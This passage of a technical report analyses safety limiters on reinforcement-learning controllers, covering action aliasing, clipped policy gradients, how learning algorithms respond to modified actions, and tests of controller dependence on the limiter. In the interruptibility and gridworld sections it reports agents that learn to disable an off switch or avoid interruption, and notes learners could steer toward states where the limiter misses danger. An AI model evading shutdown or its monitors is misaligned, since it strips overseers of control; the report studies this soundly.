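This division is this report's own, not TR 5469's, and it is useful because the problems need different responses. If the limiter determines every action, better training cannot help. A network that pushes against the limit may perform well only until the limiter is removed. A network that copies the limiter may still perform well without it, but its choice of action is no longer independent of the limiter.

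### Limits that leave no choice

For the braking car, we can prove that a fixed ceiling on acceleration is either unsafe or useless. Suppose the ceiling $u$ must keep the car safe from every state in the largest invariant safe set, whatever the network proposes. The network may propose +3 m/s² at any moment, and the car then executes $u$. So $u$ must be a safe action in all of these states.

On the edge of the set, $v^2=12d$, and the condition for a safe action from the worked example becomes

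$$0.25a^2+(v+1.5)\,a+6v\le 0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad (a+6)(a+4v)\le 0$$

The solutions lie between $-4v$ and −6. The car cannot brake harder than 6 m/s², so the only safe action at any speed above 3 m/s is −6. (Below that speed, the car stops within the half-second step.) The ceiling must therefore be −6, which turns every proposal into full braking. The car drives the same way whether a trained network or a random number generator makes the proposals, and neither can make it move off again.

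More generally, fixed bounds $l$ and $u$ are safe in every state only if the range between them lies inside all the safe action sets at once:

$$[l,u]\subseteq\bigcap_{s\in\Omega^*}\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

For the car, this intersection contains a single action.

The limiter has to use both distance and speed, because a ceiling that depends on only one of them does not help. At each distance $d$, a speed of $\sqrt{12d}$ puts the car on the edge of the safe set, so a ceiling based on distance alone must still be −6 everywhere except in the last metre. A ceiling based on speed alone fails for the same reason.

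The designer could also restrict the states in which the car may start. With a ceiling of −3 m/s², the car always brakes at 3 m/s² or more, so it is safe from 75 metres at up to 21.2 m/s. The network can then choose any acceleration between −6 and −3 m/s², but the car cannot hold its speed. With a ceiling of zero or higher, a network that never brakes will hit the obstacle from any distance. Every fixed ceiling that guarantees safety for a moving car therefore forces it to stop. An engineer can choose a looser clamp and trust the network to brake, but then the clamp no longer guarantees safety.

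This result depends on the car's momentum. A fixed clamp can work well where the action itself is the hazard, as when a gripper must not squeeze harder than a certain force. But a limiter that uses the whole state can still leave the controller too little choice if its safe set is too small. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly conservative safety check leaves only trivial actions, such as standing at the side of the road forever. They also note that a controller cannot learn properly behind a mask that permits only one or a few verified actions, because it cannot try alternatives to find the best one.

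### Different proposals, same result

When the limits do leave a choice, training can still fail to find a good action. At 75 metres and 28 m/s, projection turns proposals of 0, +1 and +3 into the same executed action, −1.79. Half a second later, the car is 61.2 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 27.1 m/s in all three cases. It receives the same reward and faces the same future, so

$$Q(s,0)=Q(s,1)=Q(s,3)=Q(s,-1.79)$$

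This is action aliasing, which Markgraf and colleagues prove occurs with projection onto any convex safe set. If a line points straight outwards from a smooth point on the boundary, projection maps every unsafe proposal on that line to that point. At a corner, it maps a whole wedge of proposals to the same point.

Even a perfect limiter causes aliasing if it uses projection, because the proof does not assume that the limits are crude. TR 5469's remedy of replacing simple limits with barrier functions therefore does not remove the problem. It can reduce it, because a less restrictive limiter leaves fewer proposals outside the safe set.

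Aliasing stops learning because training relies on slopes. For a ceiling $u$, the executed action is $\tilde a=\min(a,u)$, and its slope is

$$\frac{\partial\tilde a}{\partial a}=\begin{cases}1 & a<u\\ 0 & a>u\end{cases}$$

With the limiter in the chain, DDPG's update to the actor multiplies three slopes instead of two. For one state, the product is

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial\tilde a}\cdot\frac{\partial\tilde a}{\partial a}\cdot\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s)$$

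At a proposal of +3, the middle factor is zero, so the whole update is zero. The weights do not change, even if the critic correctly predicts that braking at 3 m/s² would be much better than braking at 1.79. The proposal may still drift because updates from other states change the same weights, but that drift does not depend on which action is best in this state.

With several action components, part of the information survives. The closed-form projection of Dalal and colleagues subtracts a multiple of the constraint's direction $g$ from the proposal. Differentiating it where the constraint is active gives the Jacobian, the matrix of all the slopes:

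$$\frac{\partial\tilde a}{\partial a}=I-\frac{g\,g^\top}{g^\top g}$$

Multiplying this matrix by $g$ gives zero, so the matrix is rank-deficient. Moving the proposal towards or away from the safe set therefore doesn't change the executed action, though moving it parallel to the boundary does.

Suppose the two components of an action must not add up to more than 1. Projection turns a proposal of (1, 1) into (0.5, 0.5), and does the same to (2, 2). Here $g=(1,1)$, and the Jacobian is

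$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

If the critic's gradient points towards reducing both components equally, the update is zero. If it points towards reducing only the first, the update lowers the first and raises the second by the same amount, so the executed action moves along the boundary when it should have moved inside.

Each additional independent constraint that becomes active removes another direction. With $k$ independent active constraints and $n$ action components, the Jacobian has rank $n-k$. At a corner where $n$ of these constraints meet, the Jacobian is zero.

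### Limiter in the environment or in the policy

Training can treat the limiter as part of the environment, so the learner learns only from its own proposals and their results, or as the last layer of the policy, with gradients calculated through it. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same either way. But aliasing affects the two arrangements differently for deterministic policies, which always propose the same action in the same state.

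If the limiter is part of the environment, the critic has to learn the value of each proposal, including unsafe ones. A perfect critic would be flat beyond the limit, giving the actor no slope to follow. A real critic is a neural network fitted to limited data, so it will usually have some slope there. Markgraf and colleagues point out that this imperfection can reduce the problem. But the accidental slope may not point back towards the safe set, so this is not a reliable remedy.

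If the limiter is part of the policy, the critic evaluates only executed actions. It can learn a useful slope at −1.79, but the policy update multiplies that slope by the limiter's Jacobian, which is zero there because of the geometry of the projection. Improving the critic would not change this. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expect aliasing to do more harm in this arrangement.

They illustrate the difference with a simulated quadrotor in one fixed state, where the best action was safe. A policy without a limiter reached that action in 50 updates. With the limiter in the environment, the policy's proposed actions never entered the safe set, and projecting them onto it would not have given the best action either. With the limiter in the policy, the proposed actions did not improve in the direction perpendicular to the set's boundary. In a similar navigation example, the policy got stuck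 at a corner of the safe set. Both examples use single states rather than full training runs, but they match the derivation.

The difference disappears for some algorithms with random policies. A2C, for example, learns the value of states instead of actions, and Markgraf and colleagues prove that its updates are identical in the two arrangements.

### Random policies and clipped actions

A random policy can escape from aliasing if some of its proposals land inside the safe set. Suppose the car's network draws each proposal from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation of 1 m/s², and the value falls steadily by $k$ for each m/s² of extra acceleration. Ignoring the negligible chance of a proposal below −6, the slope of the expected value is

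$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\mu}\,\mathbb E\big[Q(s,\min(a,u))\big]=-k\,P(a<u)$$

The update correctly pushes the policy towards more braking, but its strength depends on how often the policy proposes an action below the limit. It has half its full strength when the policy's mean action is at the limit of −1.79, 3.7 per cent when the mean is 0, and less than one part in a million when the mean is +3.

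Researchers studied this problem for motors with limited torque before it came up for safety limiters. In *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, Fujita and Maeda (2018) considered random policies whose actions the environment clips at fixed or state-dependent bounds. Beyond a bound the value is constant, but the slope of the log-probability in the ordinary policy gradient still varies between proposals, which adds noise but no information.

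Their method replaces it with the slope of the log-probability of exceeding the bound, which is the same for every proposal beyond the bound. They prove that this leaves the average update unchanged and reduces its variance. The standard method is therefore still correct on average when a clamp cuts off its actions, but it needs more samples.

In a simulated humanoid task with 17 action components, the new method raised PPO's average score over ten million training steps from 3,107 to 3,650. In another long task, where the humanoid had to stand up, PPO scored slightly lower with the new method. The proof allows the bounds to vary with the state, so it also covers a limiter that recalculates its clamp at every step.

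The same mathematics explains why a policy may settle well outside the limit. Suppose the limit, −1.79 m/s², is also the best action. If the network's mean proposal is −1.79, half its proposals fall below the limit, and the car brakes 0.40 m/s² harder than necessary on average. If the mean rises to +0.21, the clamp changes nearly all the proposals to −1.79, and the average excess braking falls below 0.01 m/s². The network gets more reward by proposing too much acceleration, because the limiter then removes nearly all the random variation.

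Fujita and Maeda describe this as an advantage of clipped normal distributions, which can select an end value with high probability just by moving the mean outwards. A distribution confined to the allowed range has to become almost deterministic to do the same. In a safety cage, this behaviour is a liability because, without the limiter, half a second at +0.21 would leave the car 61.0 metres from the obstacle when it would need 65.8 metres to stop.

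### Outputs stuck at their bounds

Deterministic policies also reach their bounds in practice. Hausknecht and Stone trained a controller for simulated football, with kick and dash power limited to 0 to 100 and directions limited to −180 to 180 degrees. They report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space* (2015) that, without enforcement, the outputs routinely exceeded these bounds after a few hundred updates.

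One response is to squash the output with a function such as the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps it between −1 and 1. Different outputs still give different actions, but the function's slope is almost zero near the limits. An input of 3 gives an output of 0.995 and a slope of about 0.01, so a small change in the input has about a hundredth of the effect it would have in the middle of the range. *Emergence of Human-comparable Balancing Behaviors by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which trained a policy to set a robot's joint angles, rejected this option because a saturated output needs many updates to move away from the limit.

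It used another of Hausknecht and Stone's methods instead, inverting gradients. If an update would raise an output $p$, the method multiplies it by

$$\frac{p_{\max}-p}{p_{\max}-p_{\min}}$$

and it treats the lower bound in the same way. The updates shrink as the output approaches the bound and change sign beyond it. For a permitted range of −6 to −1.79, an upward update keeps 29 per cent of its strength at −3. At 0 the factor is −0.43, so the update pushes the output back down. *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL* (2016) used a gentler version, which changes updates only when the output violates a bound. The reason it gives for enforcing bounds is that gradient information outside them may not be reliable.

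Inverting gradients can stop an output from drifting away, but it does not fix aliasing. If the critic is exactly flat beyond the limit, the update there is zero, so reversing it has no effect.

### Learning from the limiter's actions

A network can also end up mimicking the limiter because its training data contain the limiter's decisions. Suppose a car with a perfect limiter records its executed accelerations, and an engineer trains a new network to imitate the recordings. The original controller always proposed to hold its speed. At 75 metres, the recordings contain 0 at speeds up to 27 m/s, but the limiter's highest safe acceleration from 28 m/s upwards. Solving the earlier condition for the highest safe acceleration gives

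$$u(d,v)=-2v-3+2\sqrt{12d-3v+2.25}$$

The new network therefore learns to output $\min(0,u(d,v))$. It copies the original controller far from the obstacle and the limiter's formula near the edge of the safe set. It cannot do this perfectly, and if its errors are equally likely in both directions, about half its proposals near the edge will be slightly too high. The limiter will then still intervene often, though by small amounts.

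Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect if the algorithm records the executed action instead of the proposed one. Krasowski and colleagues list this as one of four ways to record an intervention. A policy-gradient update then makes the limiter's action more likely whenever its result was better than average.

The limiter's actions can easily make up most of the data. If proposals have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 m/s², 96 per cent of the executed actions at 75 metres and 28 m/s are exactly −1.79 m/s². As Krasowski and colleagues note, projection makes a controller explore the boundary of the safe set far more than the interior, while a fixed backup controller makes the backup action more common. Random replacement spreads the interventions evenly across the safe actions, so there is no single rule to copy.

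Sometimes engineers want a network to copy the limiter. Krasowski and colleagues describe a method by Cheng and colleagues in which a second network learns to predict the correction that a barrier function would make. The system applies the predicted correction, and the real limiter then checks the result, so safety is still guaranteed. Often the corrected action is already safe, and the system saves computing time because it doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem.

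### The loss of independence

Copying matters if engineers count the network as a second layer of protection. The chance that both layers fail in the same situation is

$$P(\text{both fail})=P(\text{limiter fails})\cdot P(\text{network fails}\mid\text{limiter fails})$$

If the network and the limiter each fail in one situation in a thousand, independently of each other, both fail together in one in a million. If the network has copied the limiter's rule, it will probably fail wherever the limiter does, and the rate at which both fail together will be close to one in a thousand.

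For example, suppose the car's limiter assumes braking of 6 m/s², but a wet road allows only 4. A network with a camera could have learned to slow down earlier on wet roads, but one trained on the limiter's actions has learned to brake as late as the limiter does. Both will therefore brake too late on wet roads.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends diversity between redundant components, such as different teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors, to make systematic failures less likely. Training a network on the limiter's output removes much of this diversity, even if separate teams built the two components. A monitor can also depend on the main network. TR 5469 mentions monitors that are simpler networks trained on the main network's output, and says that designers who use AI for a monitor should consider how independent it is.

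A safety argument that relies only on the limiter is no weaker, but engineers can no longer treat agreement between the model and the limiter as evidence that the limiter is right.

### When the limit is the right place to be

An action at the limit does not necessarily mean the model has failed. If the best action without safety constraints lies outside a convex safe set, and value falls steadily in every direction from that action, then the best safe action is on the boundary. From any point inside the boundary, a small step towards the unconstrained best action would increase the value and still be safe.

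Markgraf and colleagues use tasks of both kinds. Their navigation task always has an obstacle between the start and the goal, so the best route passes close to it and the best safe action usually lies on the boundary. Their quadrotor has to hover at a point well inside its safe set, so staying at the limit would be a mistake.

Copying the limiter is a fault only if another safe action would have achieved more. Suppose the car's only aim is to reach the obstacle as soon as possible without hitting it. A controller that always proposes +3 is then close to ideal behind a perfect projecting limiter, because the car accelerates until it reaches the edge of the safe set and then brakes fully. A network that learned to do this would have solved the task, although training it would have been unnecessary.

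### How to tell the cases apart

The simplest check is to keep the limiter but replace the network with a trivial controller that always proposes the same value, such as the highest or lowest possible action, or proposes random values. If the return stays the same, the network is contributing nothing in that test. The test does not show why, and the reason depends on what the return measures. If the return measures only time, always proposing +3 is hard to beat. If it also penalises hard braking, a network can do better by braking steadily from the start.

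The next check is the intervention rate. In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, lower intervention rates often coincided with higher returns. The size of the corrections also matters, because a network that copies the limiter imperfectly may trigger many tiny corrections, while one that pushes against the limit will need larger ones.

Finally, engineers can run the network in simulation with the limiter switched off. A network that relied on the limiter to clip its proposed actions will become unsafe near the limit, while one that copied the limiter will behave almost as before, with small violations of the limit where its copy is inaccurate.

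| Case | Trivial controller behind the same limiter | Corrections by the limiter | Limiter switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiter decides everything | Same result | Depend on what the network happens to propose | Could be better or worse |
| Network pushes against the limit | Same result near the limit | Frequent, often large | Unsafe near the limit |
| Network copies the limiter | Same result near the limit | Small | Almost unchanged |
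| Network has learned a better action inside the limit | Worse result | Rare | Almost unchanged |

With the limiter off, a network that copied the limiter can look much like one that learned a good action for other reasons. Retraining both with a slightly tighter limiter can tell them apart. Suppose the limit at 75 metres and 28 m/s moves from −1.79 to −2.5 m/s². A network that copied the old limit will now brake at 2.5 m/s², but one that learned to brake at 3 m/s² for the passengers' comfort should not change, because it already satisfies the new limit.

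## Which learning methods take the limiter into account, and which ignore it?

Some algorithms learn what works best with the limiter in place, and others learn what would work best without it. Which of these an algorithm learns depends on small details of its update rule and of the recorded data. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out the differences for several standard algorithms.

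### The policy as written and the policy as executed

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the machine executes the action the policy chose. The problem is then a Markov decision process, made up of the states, the actions, the probabilities $\mathcal P_S$ of moving from one state to another, the reward and the discount factor. Langlois and Everitt add an action selection function, $\mathcal P_A(a|\pi,s)$, which gives the probability that the machine executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the policy is $\pi$. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process.

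There are now two policies. The policy as written, $\pi$, gives the probabilities of the proposed actions, and Langlois and Everitt call it the virtual policy. The policy as executed, or empirical policy, gives the probabilities of the executed actions:

$$\dot\pi(a|s)=\mathcal P_A(a|\pi,s)$$

For a limiter $\phi$ that turns each proposal $b$ into $\phi(s,b)$, we get $\dot\pi$ by adding up the probabilities of all the proposals that end in the same executed action:

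$$\dot\pi(a|s)=\sum_{b:\ \phi(s,b)=a}\pi(b|s)$$

Suppose the braking car, at 75 metres and 28 m/s, proposes −3 m/s² with probability 0.4, and 0 and +3 with probability 0.3 each. A projecting limiter changes both 0 and +3 to −1.79, so the car executes −3 with probability 0.4 and −1.79 with probability 0.6.

The definition also covers worn actuators that no longer carry out some commands, and supervisors who inspect the whole policy before allowing an action.

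### Three update rules

The algorithms in this analysis are tabular, so they store a separate value $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. After each step, they adjust the entry for the *executed* action $a$:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\,q'-Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $q'$ is an estimate of the value of the next state, $s'$. The algorithms differ only in how they compute $q'$.

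| Algorithm | Estimate $q'$ of the next state's value |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | $\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ |
| Virtual Sarsa | $Q(s',a')$, with $a'$ a random draw from $\pi$ |
| Empirical Sarsa | $Q(s',a')$, with $a'$ the action the machine executes next |

(Sarsa takes its name from the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, state, action.)

Q-learning converges to the same values with or without a limiter, because the reward and the next state depend only on the executed action, and the maximum depends only on the table. The policy that picks the highest entry is therefore the best policy for the unlimited machine. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values. Its policy gradually becomes greedy, meaning that it picks the action with the highest value, so a draw from $\pi$ eventually gives the same result as the maximum.

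In empirical Sarsa, $q'$ accounts for interventions in the next state and, through repeated updates, in all later states. The values in the table are correct for the machine with its limiter. But when the policy picks the action with the highest value, it compares the actions as if the machine would execute each of them, without accounting for an intervention that may happen in the current state.

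Direct reward maximisation takes the limiter into account without using a table or a Bellman equation. An evolution strategy, for example, tries many slightly different policies, measures the return of each with the limiter in place, and moves towards the better ones. The measured return includes the effect of every intervention, so the method accounts for both present and future ones. However, it is less efficient because it doesn't use the step-by-step structure of the problem.

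A car trip with two decisions shows how these behaviours differ. The car first chooses between a side road, which earns a reward of 5, and a main road. On the main road it can hold its speed for a reward of 6, speed up for 10 or brake hard for 0. The limiter enforces a speed limit that the reward function leaves out, and it replaces an attempt to speed up with hard braking nine times out of ten. Rewards are not discounted.

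| Method | Road | Proposal on the main road | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning or virtual Sarsa | Main | Speed up | 1 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Side | Speed up | 5 |
| Direct reward maximisation | Main | Hold speed | 6 |

Q-learning credits the result of each intervention to braking, so its value for speeding up stays at 10 and it keeps proposing that action, which the limiter rarely allows. Empirical Sarsa also values speeding up at 10, but it values the main road at 1, the reward the car actually receives there, so it takes the side road.

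Empirical Sarsa may also fail to settle on any policy. Langlois and Everitt construct a case where one action is best as long as the policy picks it with probability below 1. Once the policy picks it with certainty, the supervisor steps in and the action becomes worse than an alternative, so no policy is greedy with respect to its own action values. The construction needs a supervisor who reacts to the policy's probabilities, whereas an ordinary limiter reacts only to the state and the proposed action.

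### The exploration condition

The convergence results for Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa assume that rewards are bounded, that learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and that the machine *executes* every action in every state infinitely often.

Without a limiter, a designer can meet this last condition with an $\varepsilon$-greedy policy, which takes a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise the action it rates highest. A limiter can block those random actions. At 75 metres and 28 m/s, for example, a strict limiter makes the car brake at 1.79 m/s² or harder, so the car never tries gentler braking, however often the network proposes it. The condition therefore fails in exactly the states where the limiter rules out some actions.

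Suppose the limiter on the main road intervenes every time instead of nine times out of ten. The entry for speeding up then never changes, so what Q-learning does depends on the table's arbitrary starting values. If the entry started at 0, the car learns to hold its speed and earns 6. If it started at 20, the car takes the main road, proposes to speed up on every trip and earns nothing.

A designer can fix this by taking the maximum over only the safe actions, both in the update and when choosing an action. Q-learning then solves the safety-critical problem that Oh and colleagues defined, and it only has to try the safe actions. However, the algorithm now takes the limiter into account, because the limits are built into it.

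### Interruptions as an earlier special case

Orseau and Armstrong had already studied one kind of modified action in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Their example is a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch more valuable ones from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot may learn to stay inside, although nobody meant the interruptions to change its task.

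They model an interruption as a temporary switch to another policy, $\pi^{INT}$. A function $I(s)$, with values from 0 to 1, determines whether an interruption is due in state $s$, for instance because an operator has pressed the stop button. A factor $\theta$ limits how often a due interruption takes effect, so the agent switches with probability $\theta I(s)$. Both belong to the agent, and neither describes how often people press the button. The policy as executed is

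$$\dot\pi(a|s)=\theta I(s)\,\pi^{INT}(a|s)+\big(1-\theta I(s)\big)\,\pi(a|s)$$

This is one particular choice of $\mathcal P_A$. It depends on the state but not on the proposal, whereas a limiter depends on both.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that ordinary Sarsa does not. In their counterexample, one action gives a reward of 1 at each step but leads to a state where interruptions happen, and another gives 0.9 and avoids that state. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first is worth 2 and the second 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the first is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to avoid it. Their remedy, Safe Sarsa, draws the next action in the update from the learner's own policy, which makes it the same as virtual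 Sarsa. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the question to several learners at once and notes that interrupting one of them may change the joint policy they learn.

Orseau and Armstrong also faced the exploration problem. They keep $\theta$, the probability that an interruption takes effect, below 1 during training and let it rise towards 1, for example as $1-c/\log t$ after $t$ steps. With $c=1$, after a million steps about 7 per cent of interruptions would still fail to take effect. A smaller $c$ lowers this figure but never to zero. A designer can accept that in a simulator, where a crash does no harm, but not for a limiter on a real car.

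### The Off-Switch and Whisky-Gold experiments

Langlois and Everitt tested their predictions on two small grid worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In both, the agent loses a point at every step and earns 50 for reaching the goal.

In Off-Switch, the direct route leads through a cell where an interruption stops the agent half the time and holds it until the episode ends. A button on a longer route disables the interruption, and the designers want the agent not to press it. In Whisky-Gold, a flask on the direct route earns 5 points, but drinking it makes 90 per cent of the agent's subsequent actions random. The designers want the agent to anticipate this and walk around the flask.

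Langlois and Everitt shrank the Whisky-Gold grid from 6 by 3 cells to 4 by 2 to make learning easier. Because random moves do less harm on a small grid, they also biased those moves away from the goal. They compared four algorithms and used the evolution strategy UH-CMA-ES as the direct reward maximiser.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
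| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

All eight results match the theory. The appendix reports the same final behaviour in every run of each algorithm, although the paper gives the number of runs as 15 in one place and 10 in another. The result for virtual Sarsa on Off-Switch is the least secure, because the agent's probability of pressing the button rose at the end of training and individual runs switched back and forth between strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate used there.

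No algorithm did what the designers wanted in both worlds, because each one either takes changes to its actions into account in both or ignores them in both. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy treat both the off switch and the whisky as things that reduce reward. More generally, a reward maximiser can learn to avoid intervention when doing so increases its reward. In a safety cage this is often desirable, because the simplest way to avoid intervention is to propose safe actions. It becomes a problem when the learner can avoid intervention in another way, such as by steering towards states where the limiter fails to detect the danger.

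### Recording the proposed or the executed action

So far, every table entry has belonged to an executed action. A designer can instead record the proposed action, which changes what the same algorithm learns. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would avoid the whisky if it recorded the action the agent chose before the random change. The change would then count as part of how the world responds.

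In the earlier braking car example, the limiter turns a proposal of +3 into −1.79. If the designer records the executed action, the learner trains on the result of braking at 1.79 m/s², which is the same with or without a limiter. The record contains no information about what +3 leads to or whether a limiter exists.

If the designer records the proposal, the learner learns that proposing +3 m/s² slows the car down, which is true only while the limiter is there. The limiter has become part of the learner's environment, so +3 looks as harmless as −1.79 (the action aliasing described earlier). Oh and colleagues compare this arrangement to a "bubble-wrapped" environment, and their proof that the best safe return remains achievable with a perfect limiter applies to it.

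When Q-learning records the car's proposed actions, its value for speeding up on the main road falls from 10 to 1, the average reward after the car proposes speeding up. Q-learning then takes the main road, holds its speed and gets a reward of 6, like the direct reward maximiser. Recording proposals works for a limiter that reacts only to the state and the proposal. If a supervisor judges the whole policy, the response to a proposal also depends on that policy, so it is no longer a fixed property of the environment.

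Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four kinds of record:

| Name | Action in the record | Reward in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Proposed | As received |
| Adaption penalty | Proposed | Minus a penalty if the proposal was unsafe |
| Safe action | Executed | As received |
| Both | One record of each kind after an intervention | Penalty for the proposal only |

When a mask removes unsafe actions from a list, it makes no difference whether the learner records the proposed action or the executed one, because the controller can only propose safe actions. When a mask rescales a continuous range, they advise against recording the executed action, because the mask changes almost every proposal and the learner would receive inconsistent data.

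The learning algorithm partly determines which action can be recorded for training. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), on-policy methods must record the action the policy proposed, while off-policy methods can also record the action executed after the limiter is applied. Recording the executed action in effect treats the limiter as an expert to learn from.

### From tables to neural networks

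The proofs assume that value estimates are stored in a finite table. A neural network has no separate entries, so training on one action also changes its estimates for others. If the limiter never lets an action through, the critic's estimate for that action is extrapolated from other data, whereas a table entry would keep its starting value. The extrapolated estimate may be better than an arbitrary starting value, but the limiter prevents the critic from getting the experience that would correct it.

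Leike and colleagues tested deep networks on the original grid worlds four years before the tabular analysis. The on-policy algorithm A2C learned to disable the off switch, while Rainbow, an off-policy extension of DQN, ignored it. Rainbow left the switch alone only after a code change made it learn from the executed action instead of the proposed one. On Whisky-Gold, Rainbow drank the whisky, but a version with Sarsa's update rule avoided it. So did a version that added up the rewards of three steps before using its value estimate, because those rewards already reflect the agent's drunken steps.

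These results agree with the tabular theory, but the evidence is thin. The grids had at most 100 cells, and the networks had two layers of 100 units. Leike and colleagues also discarded the worst quarter of the runs. They attributed the pattern to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning, but this explanation is incomplete, because Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores the limiter.

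Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and A2C, fit the theory least well. Langlois and Everitt tested the simplest of them, REINFORCE, on a choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, where the modification favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. The evolution strategy learned to put most of its probability on the worst action and averaged a reward of 0.55. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa settled on the best action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its probability between the best two actions and had the lowest average, −0.54. Langlois and Everitt say that REINFORCE differs from all the other algorithms, but leave a precise description to future work.

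In actor-critic methods such as DDPG, the distinction between the two forms of Sarsa depends on one step in computing the critic's target. Suppose the replay memory holds executed actions. If the target uses the actor's raw proposal for the next state, the update resembles virtual Sarsa, and if it passes that proposal through the limiter first, the update resembles empirical Sarsa. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the second approach with SAC, training the critic on executed actions and computing its target from the limited version of the next proposal. The target therefore evaluates the critic only at actions that the limiter would allow, which are closer to the recorded data. As with empirical Sarsa, the actor does not learn from this critic that the limiter will change its current proposal. The method adds a penalty for infeasible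 proposals, which is meant to reduce interventions as training proceeds.

*FAITH* (2026) instead records the actions the controller proposes. It trains the controller using PPO with no safety term in the reward, based on the probabilities of those proposed actions and the returns the machine obtained with its limiter. This lets the policy adapt to the interventions, but only to those of the limiter it trained with.

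## Do trained controllers come to depend on the limiter?

To test for dependence, researchers train a controller behind a limiter, then run it once with the limiter on and once with it off. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, call a controller dependent if it needs the limiter to behave safely and successfully. They trained 880 controllers to find out when dependence occurs, which they identify by a large drop in return and success when the limiter is off.

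### Three tasks and four limiters

In the first task, a motor has to keep a pendulum within one radian (about 57 degrees) of upright for 200 steps. The other two tasks are spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions. The spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from another one and has to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 m/s. Arriving faster counts as a crash. The limiter enforces a speed limit that falls from about 0.5 m/s at 150 metres to 0.24 m/s at 20 metres.

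Hamilton and colleagues built four limiters by combining two ways of checking safety with two ways of intervening. The limiter checks whether a state is safe either with a formula for the safe set or by simulating a backup controller. When it intervenes, it either switches to the backup controller or acts as a barrier filter, executing the closest action that satisfies the barrier inequalities. The docking tasks used all four limiters, and the pendulum used only simulation with switching.

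There were five ways to train:

- ordinary training without a limiter;
- ordinary training with a penalty for each violation;
- training with the limiter and no penalty;
- training with the limiter and a penalty for each intervention;
- training with the limiter, recording the executed action in place of the proposed one.

The learning algorithms were PPO (on-policy) and SAC (off-policy). Each combination had ten random seeds, and each trained controller ran 100 test episodes with the limiter on and with it off.

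### Success with the limiter on and off

The next table gives PPO results on the docking task for the limiter that simulates a backup controller and switches to it. Success is the share of episodes that ended in docking. Violations are the average number of steps per episode above the speed limit with the limiter off.

| Training | 2D, on | 2D, off | 2D violations | 3D, on | 3D, off | 3D violations |
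|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.73 | 0.27 | 144 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 149 |
| Ordinary, penalty | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Limiter, no penalty | 0.92 | 0.34 | 148 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 152 |
| Limiter, penalty | 0.73 | 0.46 | 148 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| Limiter, executed action recorded | 0.02 | 0.00 | 90 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 15 |

In two dimensions, controllers trained with the limiter and no penalty docked in 92 per cent of episodes with the limiter on, but only 34 per cent with it off. The penalty narrowed the gap but did not close it. In three dimensions, the penalised controllers did as well without the limiter as with it.

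On the pendulum, PPO controllers trained with the limiter showed no dependence on it. They scored about 988 out of a possible 1,000 with the limiter on or off, whether or not they had been penalised. It never intervened in their final tests, so switching it off had no effect.

The results differed when training recorded the executed action. On the pendulum, PPO controllers trained this way scored 851 with the limiter, which intervened on 28 of the 200 steps. Without it, they scored 307 and left the permitted range after 65 steps on average. SAC controllers trained the same way scored about 985 with or without the limiter. This fits the earlier point that an on-policy algorithm such as PPO cannot properly learn from actions its policy did not choose.

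Hamilton and colleagues conclude that controllers "sometimes" become dependent on the limiter, and more often with PPO than with SAC. The comparison between the algorithms is weak because SAC almost never learned to dock, so its controllers had hardly any success to lose, and because the reward values were chosen with PPO in mind. SAC's returns do fall sharply, which counts as dependence by the study's own criterion. For penalised controllers behind the same limiter, they fall from 0.4 to −47 in two dimensions.

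A controller can also keep completing its task without the limiter but do so less safely. Unpenalised PPO controllers trained with the limiter that uses a formula and switches to the backup controller docked in 85 per cent of two-dimensional episodes with the limiter on and 83 per cent with it off. But with it off, they broke the speed limit on 155 of 230 steps.

### How much of the gap comes from training with the limiter?

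A gap between performance with the limiter on and off doesn't prove that training with the limiter caused it. The controllers in the first row of the table were trained without a limiter, yet their success rate in two dimensions rose from 27 to 73 per cent when it was switched on. The limiter slows the spacecraft down, which helps any controller that brings it in too fast.

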